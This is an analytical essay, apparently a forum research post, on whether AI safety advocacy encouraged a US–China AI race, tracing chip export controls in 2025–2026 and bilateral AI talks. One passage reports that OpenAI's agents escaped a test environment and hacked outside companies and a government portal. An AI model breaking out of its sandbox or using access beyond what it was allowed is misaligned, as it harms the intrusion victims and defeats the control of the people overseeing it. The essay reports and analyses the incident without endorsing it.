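The harshest critics thought the result had been predictable. The AI safety community had spent years telling people that superintelligence was coming soon and would be immensely powerful, so it should have expected some of them to ignore the warning and try to build it first. Silicon Valley already offered a precedent, since worry about AGI had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and then Anthropic. Governments act more slowly than startups, but they have more reason to care about military power.

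Others replied that Aschenbrenner had made his own choices. He had written the chapter on China, and nobody had shown that the people who advised him wanted an arms race. One member compared the charge to blaming the physicists of the 1930s for the atomic bomb. This is a good defence against collective guilt but a weaker answer about causes, because a movement can train and introduce someone who then does what most of its members oppose. Many members did oppose him. One commenter on a later forum post, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, called his proposal a "warlike" safety strategy that probably increased the danger.

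A third group suspected that the movement's policy staff were more hawkish than its ordinary members. One participant had heard a rumour that several senior figures broadly agreed with the essay's chapter on China, but he put the odds that it was true at about 50% and asked them to state their views. The known support for chip controls is better evidence of a split, since many members thought any step towards confrontation was a mistake. Somebody suggested that the split arose because people in Washington who say that AI will be enormously powerful but that beating China is not urgent will find few allies.

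The remaining defence was that silence would not have helped. If powerful AI was close, people would notice as it arrived, and advocates could hardly lie about what they believed. ChatGPT's release supports this view, because it persuaded more officials than any essay had. But advocates could also warn about AI without telling officials that the first country to build it would dominate the rest, and many did. If the others had done the same, officials might have seen less reason to race for it.

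### Earlier warnings

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, warned the same forum about imaginary races in May 2022, two years before Aschenbrenner's essay. *Are you really in a race?* describes two people who feared nuclear catastrophe but still helped build or plan for nuclear weapons.

The physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would get the atomic bomb first, so in 1939 he drafted a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, and Albert Einstein signed it. Germany gave up on a large-scale bomb project in 1942, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had good evidence that it was nowhere near a weapon. The Manhattan Project continued, and the United States dropped its bombs on Japan.

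Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear war plans at RAND partly because he believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Obsolete recounts that new intelligence in 1961 showed the Soviets had four, while the United States had dozens.

Szilard's story is a better test than Ellsberg's of whether a warning can start a race, because Ellsberg mostly believed an alarm that others had raised. Even Szilard's warning did little at first. Situational Awareness itself reports that the government gave Enrico Fermi's research just $6,000, that an American committee spent months ignoring a British finding that a bomb was feasible, and that the full effort began only in December 1941. Szilard may have made the project start sooner, but the British work might well have started it without him.

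Belfield chose two cases in which the race turned out to be imaginary, so they cannot show how often such fears are wrong. Szilard's fear was also reasonable in 1939, because chemists in Berlin had recently discovered fission and Germany had begun military research on it. His story is mainly a warning to keep checking whether the rival is still racing, and the commission had never checked.

In 2023, the political scientist Nathan Sears published a wider study of ten attempts to get governments to treat something as a threat to all humanity, covering issues such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. Where these attempts failed, the great powers had usually come to see the issue as a matter of their own national security, and then competed for advantage instead of accepting limits on themselves. The attempts concerning the ozone layer, biological weapons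 and the spread of nuclear weapons at least partly succeeded.

This pattern counts against Aschenbrenner's way of presenting AI, but it does not prove that the way a technology is described determines whether countries cooperate. Great powers that already distrust each other are more likely to describe a technology in national terms and also less likely to cooperate on it. The ozone layer was also an easier case, because destroying it would not help any country win a war.

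Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, and Aschenbrenner made it himself. He wrote that America had used its military strength and offers of help with peaceful nuclear power to persuade other countries to give up the bomb, and that this was the only approach known to work. But the United States failed to get an agreement when its lead was greatest. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, planning to keep its own bombs until the system was running. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb three years later. The two countries agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1968, long after the American monopoly had ended.

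## The Trump administration's race policy, 2025–2026

Most of the officials who designed Biden's AI policy left the White House with him on 20 January 2025. Two of Donald Trump's main advisers on AI, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were venture capitalists who thought the AI risk community had misled the government. If Washington's policy of racing China had depended on that community, it should have weakened once these men took over.

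The removal was incomplete. Chris McGuire, a career civil servant who had worked on the chip controls in Biden's White House, stayed on for a time under Trump, as he explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. The community also kept its contacts in Congress. But nobody with its concerns is known to have had as much influence over Trump's chip policy as the group from CSET had over Biden's.

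### The first policies to go

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day, and with it the reporting rule that RAND had reportedly helped draft. Three days later he signed his own order, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. The rule stayed on the books for another 18 months.

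These two policies looked most like the work of people interested in compute governance. The controls that an ordinary China hawk would also have wanted lasted longer. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to send them anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China. Trump's officials also kept a rule from Biden's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which makes chip factories presume that an advanced chip falls under the AI controls unless they can show otherwise, for example because an approved company designed it. In April 2026, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) extended one of the rule's deadlines and left the rest of the rule unchanged.

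That is roughly the pattern we would expect if the community had been responsible for the executive order's safety section and the Diffusion Rule, but not for the general policy of restricting China. It isn't conclusive, because new presidents often cancel their predecessor's most recent and least popular measures, and both chip companies and hawks opposed the Diffusion Rule. The AI Safety Institute is also an exception to the pattern, since it survived, although the administration took "safety" out of its name.

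### Louder talk and faster building

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and its cover carries the slogan "Winning the Race", as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes. Most of its more than 90 recommendations concern faster permits for data centres, fewer rules, wider government use of AI and exports of American technology. It also reflects some of the safety community's concerns by calling for research into understanding and controlling AI systems.

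By 2025, then, talk of a race did not depend on the AI safety community. This is only weak evidence about where the talk began, because an argument can persist without the people who introduced it. Evidence from before 2019 is better on that question, and it also suggests that the talk began outside the community.

The administration also adopted the word "superintelligence". In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) used "super intelligence (SI) chips" for what are usually called AI chips. Companies already rent this hardware by the hour, so the use of the term is poor evidence that officials had accepted Nick Bostrom's argument.

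The government also kept speeding up AI development. In his last week Biden had ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres, and Trump replaced that order with a broader one on permits. The day after his inauguration, Trump hosted OpenAI and its partners as they announced plans to spend up to $500 billion of private money on data centres. Biden's officials had tried to combine faster building with safety reporting, and Trump's officials kept only the faster building. This is the clearest result of the removal test, because the government did not need the AI risk community to speed up American AI, and the community's departure removed a small constraint.

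### A different idea of winning

Sacks and Krishnan rejected the theory of decisive strategic advantage. In August 2025 Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. Under that theory, one company's model should have started improving itself and left the others behind, but the leading models were performing at about the same level. Krishnan wrote the same month that the notion of imminent AGI had been a distraction.

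Both men defined winning as market share, on the premise that nobody was about to gain a permanent lead. Software developers who build on one company's chips find it expensive to move to another's. A country whose chips and models the rest of the world uses will therefore set technical standards and earn the profits that pay for the next generation. On this view, the main danger is that Huawei becomes the world's supplier.

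This definition is a reason to sell chips to China, because each refused sale may give Huawei a customer. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, told CNBC in 2025 that he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

According to Phenomenal World, this remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy those chips, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. The market-share theory makes good sense for customers in Brazil or the Gulf, but it is much weaker for a government that has already decided not to depend on American suppliers and can order its companies to buy elsewhere.

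The administration never fully adopted the theory either. McGuire points out that the Action Plan itself calls computing power a strategic resource that America must keep from its adversaries.

### Seven decisions on chips

Trump's officials changed direction on denial repeatedly.

| Date | Decision | Effect on denial |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Tighter |
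| May 2025 | Stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extends the Entity List to companies that listed firms own | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspends that extension for a year | Looser |
| December 2025 | Agrees to license the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese use of chips in other countries | Tighter |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rules. Its performance score is 2,368, about 15% of the H100's, but it exchanges data with its memory very quickly, which matters a great deal for running a finished model for customers. McGuire thinks the Biden administration's failure to block it was an oversight. So in April 2025 Trump's government was briefly stricter than Biden's had been. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that it reversed itself after three months. Jensen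 Huang had lobbied Trump personally. Security experts and officials from Trump's first term protested to Lutnick that the reversal was "a strategic misstep".

The September rule aimed to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through their subsidiaries, and was not specifically about AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with Beijing. The administration could therefore devise new restrictions on China without the AI risk community, but it was also willing to trade them away.

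The H200 was a much larger concession than the H20. It calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Its performance score is nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the limit Biden had set in 2022. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, officials review license applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Exporters could sell China at most half as many of a chip as were sold to American customers, and could not take factory capacity away from those customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff when they arrived for testing.

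### Approved but not delivered

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at Commerce, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

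The Chinese government was a large part of the reason. It wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic processors and required import licenses for the H200. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number, but most of the chips the US had approved for them had to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express also repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the report is wrong.

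On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and did not explain why (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Huang was then briefly out of the job, until Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the board to take him back.

Trump's decision therefore sent far fewer chips to China in its first year than either side had expected. Washington had largely stopped blocking this generation of chip, but Beijing kept it out for much of 2026. The 880,000 approvals are better evidence of American policy than the deliveries are.

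### Brookings and the Biden officials

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) gave the best short defence of the new policy. It argued that chip controls can only delay China and that they cost American companies sales in the world's largest chip market. A delay of a few years would be worth the lost sales if the United States reached superintelligence in the meantime and gained a permanent advantage. But progress from adding more computing power seemed to have stalled, and Chinese companies were producing similar coding tools on Chinese chips. With superintelligence not imminent, the delay would do little for the United States.

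Three months later, the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos undercut the claim about a wall. The claim that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is near doesn't depend on the forecast of a wall and deserves a separate answer.

Former Biden officials disagree about the administration's policy. Jake Sullivan called Trump's decision on H200 chips "nuts". Yet according to Brookings' summary of a January 2026 article, he and Tal Feldman accepted that many decisions about chip controls depend on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or levelling off. If it is accelerating, they wanted controls at every stage of the chip supply chain, as strict as the government could enforce.

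McGuire rejects the condition. He told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the White House had never tied the policy to an intelligence explosion. Some of his colleagues were certain that more computing power would keep producing better AI, while he thought it a strong possibility. The controls seemed worth having to him either way, because better AI would help with logistics, cyberattacks and battlefield decisions even if it never became superintelligent. He estimates that Huawei will make chips with only about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2026, so an American refusal to sell would still hurt China.

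McGuire is probably right that a government can value a modest military lead. But the lead then has to be large enough to outweigh the drawbacks of the controls, which include lost sales, Chinese retaliation and faster investment in Chinese chips. His host, Sebastian Mallaby, supported the controls in 2022 and now has doubts, partly because a lead of three to six months may matter less than how quickly each country puts AI to use. Mallaby also recalled the head of a major lab telling him that slowing China for three or four years would be enough because by then "we're done", an argument for the controls that did depend on an intelligence explosion.

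*Securing the AGI Laurel*, which Barath Harithas wrote for CSIS before the H200 decision, also supports denial but agrees with Brookings about its purpose. Harithas says export controls are really about AI, and that strategic planners expect that the first country to reach AGI will found a "hundred-year dynasty". He accepts that China can already gather enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which use around 100,000 processors. Like Amodei, he expects the controls to constrain China later, when a single model may need millions. This expectation assumes the best AI will keep needing much more computing power, which Brookings doubted.

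These arguments are about whether the controls are wise. The more relevant evidence on who caused them is that Sullivan, CSIS and Brookings all connect strict denial with the expectation of superintelligence. When people who lacked that expectation took over, they loosened the controls. McGuire's testimony is the main evidence against this connection, and he has a reason to prefer a justification that doesn't depend on a disputed forecast.

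### What else changed in January 2025

The loosening could have happened for reasons unrelated to the community, most obviously Trump's own willingness to bargain with export restrictions. In 2018 he lifted a ban on selling American parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, as a favour to Xi Jinping. The Senate voted to restore the penalty through that year's defence bill, but the provision was dropped in negotiations with the House. There was no AI risk community in the White House to remove at the time.

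Nvidia also gained access to the White House around the time the advocates lost theirs. Huang had opposed Biden's export controls too, but Biden's staff imposed them anyway. We can't tell from one change of government whether the policy of denying chips to China weakened because its defenders had left or because its main opponent now had influence with the president.

Suppose, as a guess, that the H200 decision had a 60% chance if denial had depended on the advocates, and a 35% chance if it had not, given Trump's habits and Huang's lobbying. Someone who began at even odds should then end at

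$$\frac{0.60}{0.60+0.35}\approx 63\%$$

that it had depended on them. The decision is evidence for the community's influence, but not much.

Congress complicates the test further. In December 2025 it left Senator Jim Banks's proposal to give American chip buyers priority out of the annual defence act, but hawks kept trying. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). By November the Senate's version of the next defence bill contained three of the proposals, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports. The Chip Security Act would crack down on smuggling. The AI Overwatch Act, from Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips. The Match Act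 would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, sales that Ben Buchanan had wanted to end in 2022.

Groups worried about AI catastrophe also lobbied for the chip bills, and Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow. Hawks and safety advocates were therefore both involved in what Congress did while the White House was unsympathetic, so we can't tell from it whether hawks alone would have sustained denial.

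The scandal over Huang helped them both. The woman whom US officials suspected of working for Beijing had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company already accused of helping China get restricted chips. House leaders of both parties then supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Congress was still negotiating on 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

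Opponents of the bills also cited the race. A former congressman argued in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that America would win only if other countries built on its technology. He had voted in 1998 to regulate commercial satellites as munitions, and foreign manufacturers had responded by designing satellites without American parts. He warned that Huawei was benefiting in the same way, with its shipments of AI processors in China rising from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026. Some of that growth came from Beijing's own limits on Nvidia's chips, which looser American rules would not have changed.

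### The rule of November 2026

The administration's last change of direction is the best sign that the policy of denying China chips could revive without the AI safety community. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. The new rule requires exporters to get a license for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. That is roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies. The rule finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, but restored part of its worldwide reach.

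The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing it. In 2022 the Treasury had been the strongest opponent of controls on AI chips. Its reversal suggests that an agency that once doubted denying China access to AI chips can come to support it, though the scandal had made it embarrassing to do nothing.

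The new rule also relied on the old system. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out, with some disbelief, that the department now claims Biden's October 2023 rule had prohibited this kind of rental all along. Trump's officials had inherited the thresholds, the licensing system and the direct product rule, so they needed only to extend the restrictions on Chinese computing power, not decide from scratch whether to impose them. If the community helped build that system in 2022, it still had some influence in 2026 that the removal test cannot detect, even though its members had gone.

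### The charge that safety would lose the race

The administration accused safety advocates of endangering America's chance of winning the AI race, which critics on the left blamed them for starting. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The argument is that if safety rules slow American companies and China has none, China will build the most powerful systems despite caring less about safety.

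Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many effective altruists read, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which he wrote before the H200 decision. He estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. The main safety bills of the time asked the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Such tests might cost $25 million, against at least $25 billion to train a future model. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would raise the true cost to about 1% of training, and he allowed another 1% for later rules. A tenfold American advantage would then shrink to

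$$\frac{10}{1.02}\approx 9.8.$$

By contrast, he cited a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed exports of a newer chip than the H200. He argued that anyone really worried about losing should care far more about chip sales than about safety tests. Sacks, however, opposed safety regulation and supported the sales.

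Sacks's position is consistent under his own definition of winning, since both regulation and export controls could drive customers away from American companies. Alexander's reply works best against people who accept the theory of a decisive lead but still oppose safety rules.

His 1% figure also assumes mild rules. A compulsory 90-day review before release, the longest period in the draft order that Trump postponed in May 2026, would equal nearly half of a lead of six and a half months. The actual effect on the lead would be smaller, because a company could keep using and improving the model internally during the review, and Chinese developers could not copy a model they had no access to. A long pause by the United States alone would reduce the lead much more, but Alexander notes that most people who want a pause want China to join it.

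He also thought safety rules might help America. They push companies to guard their models against theft, and the chip-tracking devices that advocates want for monitoring a future treaty would make smuggling harder.

Alexander argued that the movement was no threat to American leadership. He wrote that its members "actually want to win the race with China" because they do not want dictators to control superintelligence, and he cited a Washington Examiner article crediting effective altruists with some of the strongest bills to preserve the American lead under both Biden and Trump. He was accepting the race framing for the sake of argument, and he doesn't speak for everyone in the community. But in answering the right, he concedes much of what the left alleges, at least about denial.

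## Calls to slow down and the US–China talks of 2026

Officials had often heard AI's dangers cited as a reason to stay ahead of China. In summer 2026, people inside the AI companies cited the same dangers as a reason to slow down, and by autumn the American and Chinese governments were discussing AI risks with each other. Alarm about advanced AI can therefore lead to something other than racing, though it is harder to show that it brought about the talks.

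### The letter and the essay

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. Willison, a software developer and blogger, later put the number of signatories at 1,324, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

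A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment. They had hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The breach shook Sam Altman, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," to give society time to prepare.

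The statement deals with China by making the effort international. Its signatories don't ask for a pause, and they argue that no company or country can slow down alone (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Fortune (2026) mentions the common objection that a pause would give China an advantage. Some experts answer it by proposing something like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. The signatories had largely accepted the objection, since they wanted the means to slow down together later and did not ask America to stop first.

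Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step and that Altman had promised OpenAI would match it. Only the third step would need China's agreement. On 23 September, Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat.

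Amodei's company, Anthropic, still wanted to win the race. In a 2026 paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, it wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment" and urged America not to help the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Critics of Anthropic's support for chip controls see the same tension between cooperating with China and holding it back.

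Alexandr Wang, whose January 2025 advertisement had urged Trump to win the "AI War", changed his emphasis more sharply. On 22 November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he published an essay saying it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a vastly smarter superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

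### Neither government wants to slow down

Trump rejected the appeals. He had already postponed an order on AI in May to protect the American lead. Rendall and colleagues quote his reply, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 26 September, just after agreeing to talks with China, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

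Beijing did not want a slowdown either. In mid-September, China's foreign ministry rebutted the American companies' calls for one and warned against spreading panic, according to *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng.

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The auditors resemble Amodei's first step, but none of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

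In practice the government had been less consistent. Washington had used export controls mainly to slow China, but Fortune reports that Anthropic, an American company, suspended two of its models entirely for several weeks that summer to comply with such controls.

### From an incident channel to "joint guardrails"

The AI talks with China began within trade negotiations. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue and said it was part of trade consultations that also covered tariff cuts and new boards for trade and investment (Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*).

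On 25 September the two presidents agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words. They also agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, which would next meet in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that the White House described the outcome in similar terms, but used the term "super intelligence" and said both leaders had accepted it.

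Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would staff each end of the line. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, raised much the same problem in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the November meeting to settle what counts as a major risk, how quickly each side must report a model that escapes control, and what should happen if one fails to. It also wanted more countries to have a say.

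Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had tightened its chip rules again. The next day Trump announced they would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him but says nobody explained what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start.

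Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. That would extend the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi well beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA found no such agreement in any written statement, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry spoke only of keeping AI under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems.

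It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese newspaper group UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. Neither government is known to have announced a result by early December. By then, the opening to Beijing had produced a promised channel and some spoken assurances, but no published rules.

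### Why the talks happened

Ordinary summit bargaining is probably the best explanation for why AI was on the agenda at all. The officials in charge were trade negotiators, and their presidents needed results from each of three meetings in 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks beside a $30 billion tariff framework and an extended trade truce. Biden and Xi had also used AI as a summit topic. However, George Chen, a consultant, told the newspaper that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI. Leaders who only wanted an easy announcement therefore had other choices.

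The agents' intrusions explain the form of the agreement better. Trade officials had no particular reason to think of a channel for AI incidents, but the need was obvious two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into an Australian government data portal. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. An official can share that worry without believing in AGI. Technical failures may have mattered again in November, when Trump was under pressure over outages that had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

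The evidence for the advocates' influence is mixed. ifeng reports that American AI executives were calling for coordination with China on safety standards shortly before the New York meeting. Bessent had helped to calm a dispute between Anthropic and the White House, so the executives probably had access to him. In November he put pre-release model testing on the agenda, which the AI risk community had long requested. But the executives most wanted a slowdown, which both governments had publicly rejected. The July letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking, which accounts for some of the letter's apparent influence.

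At a guess, the two governments had a 75% chance of starting an AI dialogue in 2026 with these appeals and a 60% chance without them, so the advocates' share would be 15 of the 75 percentage points, or 20%. This estimate uses the broad definition of advocates, because the leading voices were company executives and employees. The share would be smaller under the narrow definition.

Kyle Chan of Brookings offered another reason, telling The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a country that is ahead has room to negotiate. But Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead, so being ahead can make it easier for a country to talk without making it willing to give up any of its lead.

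### Would either side trust the other?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Rendall and colleagues released in October 2026, argues for going much further than a hotline. The three risks it describes are that the United States could lose the race, that the race could cause a war, and that humanity could lose control of AI no matter which country was ahead.

War is a danger partly because AI is hard to measure. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't reliably measure how much an AI system would add to a country's strength, so two governments could each expect to win a war. A country that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might also risk nuclear war to stop it, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which adds to the danger of a crisis there.

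The third risk follows from the claim that developers can build AGI faster if they don't make it safe. If so, a race rewards developers who skip safety work, encourages secrecy and leaves less time to solve the problem of control. Rendall and colleagues conclude that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race.

Two countries can share that interest and still suspect each other of cheating. Suppose, with invented figures, that each values mutual restraint at 60, winning at 100, losing at 10 and a loss of control at zero. If one country races alone, there is a 50% chance that it loses control of its AI and otherwise it wins. If both race, the chance of losing control is 70%, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. One country's expected results are then:

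| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 5 |
| Race | 50 | 16.5 |

Cheating on a rival that holds back doesn't pay, because 50 is less than 60. This is the situation Rendall and colleagues have in mind. But racing is still the better reply to a rival that races. If *r* is the probability that the rival is secretly racing, a country does better to race when

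$$50(1-r)+16.5r > 60(1-r)+5r,$$

which means when *r* is above about 47%. On these figures inspections would not have to be perfect. They would only have to keep each side's suspicion below that level.

The result depends heavily on the first 50%, the risk of racing alone. An official who put that risk at 10% would value cheating at 90, and would want to cheat even if inspectors proved that the rival was holding back. An agreement therefore needs both governments to take loss of control seriously and to believe that the other does too. Their public statements in September gave each government little reason to believe this about the other.

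Verification would also be hard. Rendall and colleagues accept that states might refuse the monitoring that a moratorium requires, and that better algorithms will probably eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. In *AI #196*, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI has published how well successive models predicted text and proposed using this to measure the pace of progress. A foreign government would need some way to check such figures. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military promise announced in Shenzhen.

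Shared safety research needs less trust. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent this. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a similar, modest step. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI more obedient can also make it more useful to a rival's army, so governments would probably keep some of their best work secret.

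Chinese experts may be open to this limited cooperation. According to Sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that China should not restrict AI's development because of "one fear or another". But he would restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, a danger close to the one Rendall and colleagues want the two governments to work on together.
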